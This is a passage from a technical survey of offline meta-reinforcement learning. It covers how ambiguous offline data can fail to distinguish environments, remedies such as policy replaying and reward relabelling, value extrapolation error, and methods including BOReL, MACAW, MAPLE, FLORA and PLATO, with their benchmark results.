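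They added an environment embedding, computed from one trajectory of random exploration, and called the method Belief-FB. A second version, Rotation-FB, also gives each environment its own region of the policy space, so that policies for different dynamics interfere less. They tested both on Ant-wind with four held-out winds:

| | Training winds | Test winds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward-backward representation | 390 | 250 |
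| Belief-FB | 680 | 550 |
| Rotation-FB | 740 | 640 |
| Given the index of the wind | 780 | 50 |

The last row supports Beck and colleagues' point about indices. The model that receives only each wind's index does best in the winds it was trained on and fails in the others.

In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether these policy spaces contain better policies than the ones the models select. They kept the pretrained policy's weights fixed and adjusted only $z$, using real returns from the new task. In their experiments, the reward changed but the dynamics stayed the same. Adjusting $z$ improved returns by 10 to 40% within a few tens of episodes, across 64 tasks and four pretrained models. Updating all the policy's weights instead caused a large initial drop in performance.

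They also tried adjusting $z$ to maximise the reward as the pretrained model reconstructs it. Doing this online sometimes made the policy worse, while optimising the true reward consistently helped. PAnDR's selection among candidates follows the same logic and is a legitimate way to adapt as long as the episodes count towards the budget. LoLA, one of the two methods that Sikchi and colleagues propose, improved steadily without an initial drop. It does this by trying several values of $z$ from the same starting state, which requires resetting the environment to states the agent has already visited. This is possible in a simulator, but a physical robot can't be reset to the middle of a stride.

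## When offline data cannot tell environments apart

PD-VF and PAnDR learned from data in which every policy had run in every training environment. Ordinary logs are rarely so complete. Usually, each recorded agent acted in only one environment, where it learned to do well. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference and Adaptive Correction*, from 2026, still assumes one behaviour policy for each training environment. Such logs can lack the evidence needed to tell the environments apart, however many episodes they contain.

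### One environment or two

In the earlier example of a goal hidden in one of five cells along an arc, one agent might train with the goal in cell 2 and another with the goal in cell 4. Each agent's log shows it walking to its goal cell and collecting reward. Two environments with one goal each would produce these logs, but so would a single environment with goals in both cells, if one agent had settled on cell 2 and the other on cell 4. Nothing in the logs rules this out, because neither agent visited the other's cell. Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar call this problem MDP ambiguity in *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, the published version of their 2020 paper.

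The two logs contain different cells, but that difference could come entirely from the policies, whereas the encoder has to learn how the environments differ.

The problem affects agents that learn a belief by predicting rewards, as VariBAD does. In these logs, every agent that reaches the semicircle finds a reward there, so the decoder learns to expect a reward wherever on the semicircle the agent arrives. Dorfman and colleagues plotted the belief of an agent trained on such data and found that the agent believed the reward was at the first point it visited on the semicircle.

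On the five-cell arc, an agent with this belief would walk to some cell and stay there. If it chose the same cell in every episode, it would be right one time in five and earn an average of 7 over five episodes. The planning agent earned 33, and even the Thompson-sampling agent earned 21, because it ruled out the cells it had found empty. More logs of the same kind would not help, because none would show an agent arriving at an empty cell.

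### The definition and the condition

Suppose the data come from environments $\mathcal{M}_1, \dots, \mathcal{M}_N$, and behaviour policy $\pi_i$ collected the data in $\mathcal{M}_i$. Let $P_{\mathcal{M},\pi}(s,a,r,s')$ be the distribution of transitions that policy $\pi$ produces in environment $\mathcal{M}$. The data are ambiguous if, for some pair $i \neq j$, there are one MDP $\mathcal{M}^*$ and two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

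$$P_{\mathcal{M}_i,\pi_i} = P_{\mathcal{M}^*,\pi} \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_{\mathcal{M}_j,\pi_j} = P_{\mathcal{M}^*,\pi'}.$$

$\mathcal{M}^*$ must belong to a hypothesis set, which contains the MDPs that the learner considers possible. If no such $\mathcal{M}^*$ exists for any pair, the data are identifiable. The definition compares whole distributions, so it describes what remains uncertain even with infinite data.

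Dorfman and colleagues give a condition that guarantees identifiability. A state-action pair is identifying for two environments if their rewards or dynamics differ there. The data are identifiable if, for every two environments, at least one identifying pair occurs in the data from both. This works because $\mathcal{M}^*$ would have to match both environments at that pair, which is impossible because they differ there.

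They prove only that the condition is sufficient, but it is also necessary when the hypothesis set contains every possible MDP. If two environments agree on every state-action pair that appears in both logs, a single MDP can match the first environment on the pairs in the first log and the second environment on the pairs in the second. Each agent would have produced the same log in this combined MDP. Even a better encoder therefore can't tell from these logs whether they came from two environments or one. Telling them apart requires different data or knowledge from outside the data.

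### Which environment families pass

Whether a family of environments meets the condition depends on where the environments differ and where the recorded agents went. Suppose each agent has learned to do well in its own environment.

Offline data can usually tell environments apart when rewards are dense. In Half-Cheetah-Vel, the cheetah loses reward in proportion to the gap between its speed and a hidden target. At a speed of 0.5, it loses 0.5 per step if the target is 1 and 1.5 if the target is 2. Every cheetah starts from rest and passes through low speeds, so the logs for different targets contain comparable transitions with different rewards.

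Dorfman and colleagues use a simpler wind environment than Ant-wind, and it also passes. A point moves according to $s' = s + a + w$, where $w$ is the wind. Subtracting $s$ and $a$ from $s'$ gives the wind from any single transition, and all the agents travel along roughly the same line from start to goal. Ant-wind should pass for the same reasons.

Offline data cannot tell environments with sparse goals apart, because they differ only near the goals and each recorded agent visits only its own goal. The same problem can arise when the dynamics vary. A robot that inserts a peg into a hole learns the hole's position mostly at the hole, and each recorded robot went straight to its own hole. In Escape-Room, a point robot must leave a circular room through an opening whose position varies. Two rooms differ only at their openings, where one has a gap and the other a wall.

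Dorfman and colleagues chose seven families for their experiments, four that should be ambiguous and three that should not:

| Family | What varies | Training environments | Expected to be ambiguous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gridworld, five by five | Goal cell | 21 | Yes |
| Semi-circle | Goal, with reward only near it | 80 | Yes |
| Ant-Semi-circle | The same, for a four-legged robot | 80 | Yes |
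| Escape-Room | Position of the opening | 60 | Yes |
| Half-Cheetah-Vel | Target speed | 100 | No |
| Reacher-Image | Target of a two-link arm that sees only images | 50 | No |
| Wind | Wind on a point robot | 40 | No |

They note that most earlier studies of meta-RL, online and offline, used families of environments that can be told apart from offline data. Good results on those benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a method can handle sparse goals or hidden exits.

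### Why other learners escape it

In online meta-RL, the same adapting policy runs in all the training environments. Until it finds evidence of which environment it is in, it behaves the same way in each, so it will sometimes walk to cell 2 when the goal is in cell 4. That visit earns no reward, and the encoder learns from it. The agent may still explore too little, but it can collect the missing evidence.

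Ordinary offline reinforcement learning has only one environment, but gaps in the data leave some uncertainty about what it is like. Ni and colleagues favour a Bayesian approach that treats every environment consistent with the dataset as possible. The resulting distribution over environments becomes the agent's prior when it starts to act.

Staying close to the recorded actions, the usual offline safeguard, doesn't work on the arc because an agent in a new environment has to search, and none of the recorded agents searched.

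### Running every policy everywhere

Dorfman and colleagues' remedy, policy replaying, changes how the data are collected. For each episode in an environment, the collector draws one of the $N$ behaviour policies at random and runs it there. The policy that learned to walk to cell 2 is therefore also run when the goal is in cell 4, and the log records that it found nothing.

Replaying is guaranteed to make the data identifiable if, for every environment $i$ and every other environment $j$, policy $\pi_i$ has some chance in environment $i$ of reaching an identifying pair, meaning a state-action pair on which $i$ and $j$ differ. In the proof, the same random mixture of policies runs in both environments. As long as the dynamics agree along the way, the mixture visits the same state-action pairs with the same probabilities in both, so it reaches the identifying pair in both. If the dynamics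 differ at an earlier pair, that pair is itself identifying and appears in both logs.

Dorfman and colleagues compare this way of collecting data to running randomised controlled trials in medicine. The comparison fits well because, in ordinary logs, the environment determines which policy ran, much as a patient's condition determines which treatment a doctor picks. When the policy is drawn at random, it no longer depends on the environment.

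Policy replaying requires access to the training environments, so it can't help someone who has only existing logs. Dorfman and colleagues present it as a guideline for future data collection. It also involves running policies in environments they weren't trained for, where they are likely to do badly. This does little harm in a simulator, but a real robot may fall if it uses a gait fitted to a different wind, and few hospitals would give patients treatments chosen for someone else.

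Raileanu and colleagues trained PD-VF, and Sang and colleagues trained PAnDR, on data collected through a form of policy replaying, so their results don't show how either method would perform with ordinary logs. The main problem with ordinary logs would probably be training the value function, which has to predict how a policy performs in different environments. With fifteen policies and fifteen environments, the logs would cover only 15 of the 225 pairings, and each policy would appear in just one environment. Ambiguity in the sense defined here would probably be a smaller problem, because wind, currents and electric charges affect nearly every movement.

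### Changing the rewards after the fact

If the environments share their dynamics and differ only in reward, replaying needs no new episodes. The robot's path would have been the same in the other environment, and only the rewards would have changed. Reward relabelling takes an episode from environment $i$, replaces each reward with what environment $j$ would have given,

$$\hat{r}_t = R_j(s_t, a_t),$$

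and adds the episode to the data for $j$. The walk to cell 2, relabelled for the environment with its goal in cell 4, becomes a walk that earns nothing.

This requires shared dynamics, so it can't help with Escape-Room or peg insertion. It also requires a program that can compute the reward for every training environment at any state and action. Dorfman and colleagues call this assumption "mild", because whoever sets a robot a goal usually writes the reward function. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it a strong assumption, because in many real settings people may have to label the data to compute the reward. *MAHALO* (2023) describes logs that typically contain rewards only for the task they were recorded for, because labelling them for every task is expensive.

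Both views are right about some cases. A program can compute the distance to a goal for any recorded position, but it can't determine how a customer who clicked on one advertisement would have responded to a different one.

Relabelling was already common in multi-task learning. *Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reuses episodes across tasks under the same assumption of shared dynamics, and *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relabels exploration data with the rewards of all the tasks it later tests. In that work, relabelling is meant to give each task more data. When it is used to resolve ambiguity, the most useful episodes are often the ones that earn no reward after relabelling.

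This affects which episodes to choose. If a learner gave an episode to another environment only when it earned a high return there, the encoder would still never see an empty cell. *Hindsight Foresight Relabeling for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Peng and Gangwani, 2021) makes a similar point about online meta-training, where it uses relabelling to reduce the interaction needed. Its method scores an episode for each environment by the return the agent gets there after adapting with that episode. In the paper's example, a robot moves in a square with the goal in one of four corners, and each environment has a penalty area in the same quadrant as its goal. A path over one of these areas returns −58 in that area's environment and −20 in the other three. Choosing by return would therefore not assign the path to the one environment it identifies, whereas the paper's score ranks that environment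 highest. The method did better than other relabelling methods, and the paper also compares it with the random choice that Dorfman and colleagues use.

When the reward function is missing, a constant reward might be enough to label borrowed episodes. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* finds that using zero or the lowest possible reward can work in ordinary offline learning. For sparse goals, zero would often be the correct label. In Semi-circle, the goals lie on an arc of radius 1 and the agent earns reward within 0.2 of its goal. An agent resting at the centre of its own goal would also be inside another randomly drawn goal about 12% of the time, and zero would be wrong only in those cases. The paper doesn't use these labels to train an encoder, so it doesn't test whether they would resolve ambiguity.

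### BOReL

Dorfman and colleagues combined the two remedies with an off-policy version of VariBAD and called the result BOReL, for Bayesian offline reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

1. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent trains in each environment, and BOReL keeps its complete training log.
2. BOReL joins consecutive episodes into longer trajectories, usually two at a time. It replaces half the episodes in each trajectory with replayed or relabelled ones.
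3. VariBAD's encoder and decoder train on these trajectories.
4. The encoder runs along every trajectory, and BOReL attaches the belief at each step to the recorded state.
5. An off-policy algorithm trains on the resulting transitions, in which the state now includes the belief.

The fourth step needs whole trajectories, not a shuffled set of single transitions, because the belief depends on everything the agent has seen so far.

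The tests measured average reward in unseen environments over the first two episodes (four for Gridworld, one for Wind). Each result is the average of three runs. The results match what the condition predicts. In the four families that should be ambiguous, BOReL did poorly without replaying or relabelling and much better with it. In the other three, the remedies made little difference.

The agents also learned to search, which none of the recorded agents had done. In Escape-Room, for example, an agent that hit the wall moved along it until it found the opening, and in the next episode it went straight out.

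The results also suggest that the formal condition is too lenient in practice. In the main experiments, the recorded agents started from random positions in a large region. In Ant-Semi-circle this region included the arc, so some episodes probably began on another environment's goal. Those few transitions would satisfy the condition, yet performance without relabelling was still poor. An encoder that learns from finite data needs more than a few such transitions.

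BOReL outperformed PEARL, which trained online, and MBML, which trained offline. PEARL and MBML both act on their current guess about the environment, and BOReL did better in the sparse families because it searches instead. The result in Wind is less informative because the score covers only the first episode, and PEARL doesn't update its guess until that episode ends. Dorfman and colleagues expect that PEARL would match BOReL there if it updated after every step. An online version of BOReL reached higher final returns than the offline one, which they attribute to the quality of the offline data.

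Another experiment varied where the recorded agents started in Ant-Semi-circle. It also tested conservative Q-learning, which lowers the value estimates of actions absent from the data. The table gives average returns and standard deviations.

| Starting positions in the data | BOReL | BOReL with conservative Q-learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anywhere in the region | 171.8 ± 7.0 | 176.0 ± 10.2 |
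| Anywhere except on the arc | 102.8 ± 32.7 | 116.6 ± 19.9 |
| One fixed position | 99.2 ± 27.4 | 112.4 ± 31.3 |

Less varied starting positions reduced the return by up to 42%, and nearly all of the loss came from removing the positions on the arc. Conservative Q-learning added 4 to 14 points, which is within the spread of three runs. Dorfman and colleagues conclude that the variety of the data matters far more than the choice of offline algorithm.

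Ambiguity probably didn't cause the loss, because relabelling can supply empty goals from any starting position. A searching robot has to walk along the arc, but the data contains almost no such paths when agents start at one fixed point and head for their own goals. Relabelling changes the rewards on recorded paths but can't add new ones. Even so, the agents trained from a fixed starting position learned to search for the goal.

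In this family, the data-collecting agents never reached the goal when they were rewarded only near it. Dorfman and colleagues therefore trained them with a reward that grew as they approached the goal, and put the sparse rewards into the logs afterwards. Relabelling could not have helped with logs from agents trained on the sparse rewards, because those agents would never have visited a place where two environments differ.

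### What later methods add

Later methods have changed the encoder, the setting or the information available to the agent, and none of the ones below weakens the condition.

*ContraBAR* (2023) replaces VariBAD's encoder and decoder with a belief model trained by contrastive learning. Offline, it attaches beliefs to the recorded states, as BOReL does, with competitive results. Dorfman and colleagues had already noted that their analysis also applies to contrastive models.

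FOCAL trains its encoder separately from the policy and assumes that each transition could have come from only one environment. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (2023) points out that this assumption fails with sparse rewards, where many environments share the same unrewarded transitions. A later version of FOCAL with attention was more robust. Attention can give more weight to the few informative transitions in a log, but it can't help if the agents that collected the data never reached the states that distinguish the environments.

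Qian and colleagues (2026) still list sparse rewards and incomplete coverage among the conditions that make it harder to infer the environment. Their method includes a learned world model. Such a model can generate transitions in regions the logs don't cover, but if it was trained only on those logs, its reward predictions there are guesses.

Supplying recorded context at test time can hide the problem. Suppose an encoder has learned that the reward is wherever the recorded agent went. That rule gives the right answer if the context from a new environment comes from a competent agent, but it would fail if the agent being tested had to search for the goal itself. A benchmark that supplies context from competent agents therefore can't detect the failure.

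Some approaches use information from outside the logs. In *Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent receives a description of each training environment and of the new one. This helps when an engineer can describe the new environment in advance, but not when a robot has to work out the wind conditions for itself.

Dorfman and colleagues suggest that future work could also design exploration policies that make the data identifiable, or narrow the hypothesis set. If the designer knows that each arc has exactly one goal, the environment with two goals is ruled out, and the original logs become identifiable without replaying. The designer would have to build this rule into the agent's belief update, because a network that learns the update from the logs would still have no examples of an agent reaching an empty cell.

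## Learning values from offline data

Even when the learner can use the logs to distinguish environments, it still has to work out which actions are good. The logs provide evidence only about recorded actions, so the learner can't use them to correct mistakes about other actions.

### An action that nobody recorded

Suppose a robot has one state, standing, and two actions. Stepping earns a reward of 1 and leaves the robot standing. Lunging makes it fall and earns nothing. The logs contain thousands of steps and no lunges. With a discount factor of 0.9, stepping forever is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

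Q-learning, a standard off-policy algorithm, assumes that the agent will next take whichever action has the highest estimated value:

$$Q(\text{step}) \leftarrow 1 + 0.9\,\max\{Q(\text{step}),\,Q(\text{lunge})\}.$$

The network also outputs a value for lunging, but the logs contain no data to constrain it. Suppose this value is always 10% above the value of stepping. The update becomes $Q(\text{step}) \leftarrow 1 + 0.99\,Q(\text{step})$, which settles at 100 instead of 10. With a 20% margin, the multiplier is 1.08 and the values grow without limit. In both cases the policy lunges, and no new data corrects the estimate.

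*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) attributes this extrapolation error to a mismatch between the recorded actions and those the new policy would take. Estimates for recorded actions can also be poor if the behaviour policy rarely took them, because the network mostly fits the common ones. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) explains that taking the maximum favours overestimated values. Raising one action's value can also raise the values of similar actions, which creates the loop in the example.

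The usual remedy is pessimism. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pessimistic value iteration, which subtracts a penalty $\Gamma$ that is large where data are scarce:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) + \hat{P}\hat{V}(s,a) - \Gamma(s,a).$$

The first two terms are the estimated reward and the estimated value of the next state. In the example with the 10% margin, a penalty above 1 on lunging brings the value of stepping back to 10. The same penalty would apply even if lunging were an excellent move.

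### Many small datasets

Meta-learning adds the environment embedding $z$ as an input to the value function, giving $Q(s,a,z)$. The logs may contain an action, such as a lunge, in one wind but not in another. The network then estimates the action's value in the second wind by generalizing from the first, and this estimate may or may not be accurate. Each environment has its own small dataset, so there are many such gaps. A new environment has no training data, and its embedding may lie between or beyond the embeddings used to train the value function.

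Mitchell and colleagues saw these problems when they trained PEARL offline. It made little steady progress on any of their four benchmarks, which they attribute to extrapolation error and to the general instability of learning values from other value estimates. They then gave it seven times as much data per environment on Cheetah-Vel, the cheetah with varying target speeds. It learned fairly well with 5 to 20 training environments. It failed with fewer, where the encoder gave the policy too little information about the environment, and with more, where the encoder and value networks often became unstable.

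### MACAW

MACAW, Mitchell and colleagues' offline counterpart to MAML, uses regression on recorded data in both loops. It learns initial weights $\phi$ for a value function and $\theta$ for a policy. One round of meta-training has four steps:

1. Draw two separate batches from each training environment's log.
2. Use the first batch to adjust the value function by a gradient step.
3. Use the same batch and the adjusted value function to adjust the policy.
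4. Measure both on the second batch, and change $\phi$ and $\theta$ so that the adjusted versions would have done better.

The value function predicts the return $G(s,a)$ that followed each recorded action:

$$\mathcal{L}_V = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(V_\phi(s) - G(s,a)\right)^2\right].$$

The observed return used as the target contains no value estimates, so errors in the estimated values of unrecorded actions can't affect it. It also suits a short inner loop because it already includes distant rewards. Q-learning passes information about those rewards back through one value estimate after another, which can take many updates.

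The policy then imitates the recorded actions, with more weight on those that turned out better than expected:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AWR}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{G(s,a) - V_\phi(s)}{T}\right)\right].$$

The difference $G - V$ is the advantage, and the temperature $T$ controls how much the weights differ. With $T=1$, an action whose return is 1 higher than expected gets a weight of 2.72, and one whose return is 1 lower gets 0.37. This loss is called advantage-weighted regression.

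An action's observed return depends on what the behaviour policy did next, so a good action followed by a mistake gets a low score. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that using observed returns may limit how far MACAW can improve during later online training.

### What the plain gradient loses

Advantage-weighted regression works less well as an inner loop because its gradient mixes a recorded action with its weight. If the policy's average action is currently 0, a recorded action $a$ with weight $w$ pushes that average in proportion to $wa$. An ordinary action far from the average, such as 1 with weight 1, gives the same push as an excellent action close to it, such as 0.1 with weight 10. The two actions may indicate different environments, but a single gradient step produces the same update for both.

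MACAW therefore adds a second output to the policy network, a prediction $A_\theta(s,a)$ of the advantage, with its own loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADV}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(A_\theta(s,a) - \left(G(s,a) - V_\phi(s)\right)\right)^2\right].$$

The gradient of the advantage-prediction loss reveals the advantage, and therefore the weight. Dividing the gradient of the weighted policy loss by this weight then recovers the action. The action and advantage outputs share most of the network, so the gradient of the advantage-prediction loss also changes the policy. MACAW uses this loss only for adaptation and never uses the predicted advantage to choose an action.

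Another limitation comes from the network's layers. For a single training example, one gradient step changes a layer's weight matrix by a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. MACAW's weight-transform layers compute the weight matrix $W$ and bias $b$ from a learned vector $c$:

$$(W, b) = \text{reshape}(Mc).$$

A gradient step on both $M$ and $c$ can change $W$ by a matrix of rank up to the number of components in $c$. The layer can represent the same functions as before, but one step can change it in more ways. It also needs many more parameters. In a separate image-classification test, a network with 128 units per layer grew from about 153,000 parameters to 4.9 million, but it outperformed a standard network widened to a similar size.

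### Results with recorded context

Mitchell and colleagues used the complete training histories of ordinary reinforcement-learning agents as offline data. They tested MACAW on the cheetah with varying speeds and varying directions, on Ant-Dir, and on a walker with varying physical parameters (Walker-Params). Over four runs, only MACAW consistently outperformed a meta-learned imitator. Multi-task training followed by 20 gradient steps of fine-tuning made progress on the cheetah but adapted poorly on the ant and the walker.

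The extra loss mattered most when the context came from earlier in the recorded agents' training, when their policies were worse. With context from a nearly optimal policy, MACAW did well without the loss, since adaptation was then close to copying a demonstration. MACAW also learned reasonable policies on Cheetah-Vel with only three training environments.

In another experiment, the agents first adapted to 256 recorded transitions from the test environment and then continued learning online. The table gives average returns:

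| | Before online training | After 10,000 steps | After 20,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheetah-Vel, MACAW | −121.6 | −64.0 | −60.5 |
| Cheetah-Vel, offline PEARL | −273.6 | −301.8 | −297.1 |
| Ant-Dir, MACAW | 251.9 | 370.2 | 376.5 |
| Ant-Dir, offline PEARL | −135.3 | 57.0 | 123.9 |
| Walker-Params, MACAW | 324.9 | 286.0 | 296.9 |
| Walker-Params, offline PEARL | 204.6 | 117.8 | 178.3 |

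MACAW's gains came almost entirely in the first 10,000 steps. Online training made it worse on Walker-Params, the only one of the three benchmarks in which the dynamics vary. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the varying dynamics may be the reason, but one benchmark is weak evidence, and PEARL also got worse on Cheetah-Vel, where only the reward varies.

MACAW adapts using a recorded log or, in one experiment, 30 episodes from a random policy. It does not learn an exploration policy. Its inner loop is consistent in the same sense as MAML's, but this helps only if the data is informative.

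### Fine-tuning under changed dynamics

*Residual Learning and Context Encoding for Adaptive Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Nakhaei, Scannell and Pajarinen, 2024) studies fine-tuning when the dynamics change. The offline data come from one environment, but during online training the robot's link masses and joint damping change by factors between 0.75 and 1.25 at the start of every episode.

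ReLCE keeps the offline policy fixed and trains a second policy to correct it. The executed action is 75% the offline policy's action and 25% the correction. An encoder turns the last ten transitions into an embedding, which the correcting policy receives together with the state and the offline policy's action. The encoder learns by predicting future states, with an added loss that keeps embeddings from the same episode similar.

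The table shows scores after 250,000 online steps, averaged over ten runs, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. Adaptive BC fine-tunes the offline policy without using history. The recurrent version also corrects the offline policy but learns its memory directly from reward.

| | Adaptive BC | Recurrent correction | ReLCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, medium-quality data | 102.6 | 65.2 | 94.7 |
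| Cheetah, medium-quality data | 83.4 | 40.6 | 92.9 |
| Walker, medium-quality data | 73.0 | 32.8 | 90.8 |
| Inverted pendulum | 72.7 | 98.2 | 100.0 |

Adaptive BC did better than ReLCE on Hopper with all three datasets that Nakhaei and colleagues tried, so a single robust gait seems to be enough for that task. They added the pendulum task because the right force depends strongly on the pendulum's mass, which they varied by a factor of 20. Both methods with memory did better than the others on it. ReLCE's score falls at the start of fine-tuning, while the correction is still untrained. Once trained, the correction needs only ten transitions to adjust to new dynamics, but its 250,000 training steps require live access to varied environments.

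### Inserting connectors with a real robot

In *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2021) trained a KUKA robot arm to insert connectors into sockets. Learning to insert a single connector from scratch usually takes hours. They recorded an average of 500 reinforcement-learning episodes and 20 human demonstrations for each of 11 plug-and-socket pairs.

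The ODA method combines an advantage-weighted policy with a PEARL-style encoder that takes demonstrations as input. The value function learns from its own estimates, but its targets use the recorded next action, so they don't depend on the value of an unrecorded one. For a new connector, a person supplies a few demonstrations and the robot tries the resulting policy. If the policy fails, the robot fine-tunes all the networks online, which typically takes five to ten minutes.

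ODA succeeded in 100 out of 100 attempts on each of 13 test tasks after at most 30 minutes of adaptation. The tasks included fitting a computer memory module, which has tight tolerances. The start position varied by up to a millimetre in ways the policy couldn't observe. This is strong evidence that offline meta-training can be useful on real hardware. However, the demonstrations removed the need to explore and avoided the context shift that comes with self-collected data.

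### Treating gaps in the data as possible environments

Pessimism makes sense if the agent can't learn after training. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, argue that it is often the wrong choice for an agent that can. In one of their examples, an agent must leave a room with four doors, only one of which is unlocked. An image indicates which one, but the agent may misread it because it learned to read such images from a small dataset. A fixed deterministic policy that misreads the image tries the same locked door until the episode ends, while an adaptive policy tries another door.

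Like Ni and colleagues, Ghosh and colleagues take a Bayesian approach, in which the MDPs consistent with the dataset form the agent's prior and the problem becomes a Bayes-adaptive MDP. They prove that the best policy must in general use the history, and that the best policy without memory can be far worse, however pessimistic it is. Their algorithm trains several value functions and reweights them during the episode according to how well each fits what the agent has seen.

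*Offline Model-based Adaptable Policy Learning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces MAPLE, which applies the idea to learned dynamics models. In the paper's example, a robot can get a reward of 1 each time it goes round a known loop, or take an action whose outcome is missing from the data. That action leads to either a reward of 100 or a penalty of 20, and a policy restricted to known actions never finds out which. If both outcomes are equally likely, trying the action once yields an average reward of 40, and the agent can repeat it if the outcome is good. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the case for trying is much weaker when mistakes are irreversible.

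MAPLE trains 20 models on the offline data and keeps 14. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere. For each simulated episode, MAPLE picks one model, starts from a recorded state and runs a policy with a recurrent memory for ten steps. As in RL², the policy has to use its memory to identify which model it is in. MAPLE penalises uncertain transitions less than its predecessor MOPO, which also learns from several models but doesn't train its policy to adapt.

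Over three runs on 12 standard offline datasets, MAPLE had the best score on seven datasets and beat MOPO on ten. Using 200 models and 20-step episodes raised its score from 42.5 to 95.3 on Hopper with mixed medium and expert data, but lowered it from 63.5 to 55.4 on the corresponding cheetah data. Training took ten times as long. The policy can overfit to a small set of models. With 50 models and 40-step episodes, MAPLE did worse than MOPO on the walker's medium-quality data, and increasing the number of models to 200 restored its performance.

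These tests evaluate the agent in the same environment the data came from. They show that an agent can adapt to gaps in its knowledge of one environment, which is a different problem from adapting to new wind conditions.

### Predicting the return before deployment

Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many nominally offline methods choose their settings by testing policies in the real environment. Reported interaction counts rarely include these tests. Their method, SOReL, trains an RL²-style policy across an ensemble of learned models and uses the policy's median return in those models to predict its return in the real environment. The spread of the returns indicates how reliable the prediction is.

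On data with broad coverage, SOReL's average error in predicting return was 120 on the cheetah and 70 on Hopper, compared with 470 and 550 for fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method. The cheetah figure includes only the dataset sizes for which SOReL's own diagnostic indicated a reliable model. To make the comparison fair, Fellows and colleagues erased the policy's memory at every step, so these figures don't measure how well SOReL predicts the return of an adapting policy.

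They also bound the return lost by acting on the learned models:

$$\text{loss} \le 2R_{\max}\,\sup_\pi\sqrt{1 - \exp\left(-\frac{I_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right)}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss and $I_\pi$ measures the models' error in the states policy $\pi$ visits. The bound is loose for long tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 0.0001, it allows a loss of about 20% of $R_{\max}$. In practice SOReL estimates part of the error on the recorded data, which may not cover the states the new policy visits. Fellows and colleagues expect the models to disagree more in states the data does not cover, which would at least provide a warning.

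### Correcting values for each embedding

Two methods from 2026 deal with unreliable values in the multi-environment setting itself. FLORA, from *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference and Adaptive Correction*, splits the value into two parts:

$$Q(s,a,z) = \psi(s,a,z)^\top W(z).$$

The vector $W$ describes what the environment rewards, and $\psi$ predicts the discounted sum of future features that those rewards depend on. Separating the two speeds up adaptation when the data are good. But FLORA learns $\psi$ from its own estimates at the next action, which can introduce extrapolation error. On poorer data, the values sometimes diverged.

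To correct this, FLORA trains two copies of $\psi$ and replaces the target with their mean plus $\alpha$ times their disagreement, where $\alpha$ lies between −1 and 0. It adjusts how often it uses each value of $\alpha$ according to whether returns rise or fall from one episode to the next. Training is not fully offline if those returns come from running the current policy, but returns taken from the logs don't measure that policy.

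FLORA had the highest average success rate over six runs on all eight Meta-World robot-arm families tested, each with 40 training and 10 test environments. Most margins were small. On Push, FLORA reached 50.1% against 49.6% for the best competitor, with standard errors above 11 points for both. The largest margin was on Plate-Slide-Back, where FLORA reached 73.3% against 61.8%, with standard errors above 30 points. FLORA also had the highest return for a point robot in varying wind.

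PLATO, by Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, prepares the policy for embeddings outside the training range. It pushes each training embedding away from the average of the batch, runs short simulated episodes there with an ensemble of learned models, and trains the policy on them. Each simulated step has the weight

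$$w = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda u},$$

where $u$ is the disagreement between the models and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pessimism. The value function itself learns only from recorded transitions.

Jeong and colleagues held out part of the parameter range in each of eight families and compared PLATO with five earlier methods, over five runs. PLATO had the highest average return outside the training range in all eight. Four of them show how much the margin varies:

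| | Best earlier method, outside the range | PLATO, outside the range | PLATO, within the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant-Dir | 68 | 139 | 617 |
| Humanoid-Dir | 687 | 806 | 858 |
| Hopper-Friction | 366 | 369 | 526 |
| Walker-Friction | 454 | 649 | 682 |

Removing the pessimistic weight lowered returns outside the range in all six families tested, as did training the value function on simulated transitions. Jeong and colleagues prove that such training can bias the values in proportion to the models' error, which is likely to be large at embeddings absent from their training data.

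PLATO doesn't remove extrapolation error. In the simulated episodes, the policy learns to choose actions with a high $Q(s,a,z)$ at the shifted embeddings, but the value function was never trained on those embeddings. The weight reduces the influence of steps on which the dynamics models disagree, but it doesn't detect an error in $Q$ when the models agree.

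## Context recorded by one policy and gathered by another

A policy that takes an environment embedding as input depends on the encoder that computes the embedding. During offline meta-training, the encoder receives only context that the behaviour policies recorded, but in a new environment it receives context that the agent gathers itself. This difference is called context shift. Qian and colleagues warn that context shift can make the encoder unreliable, so that the agent misjudges which environment it is in and adapts badly.

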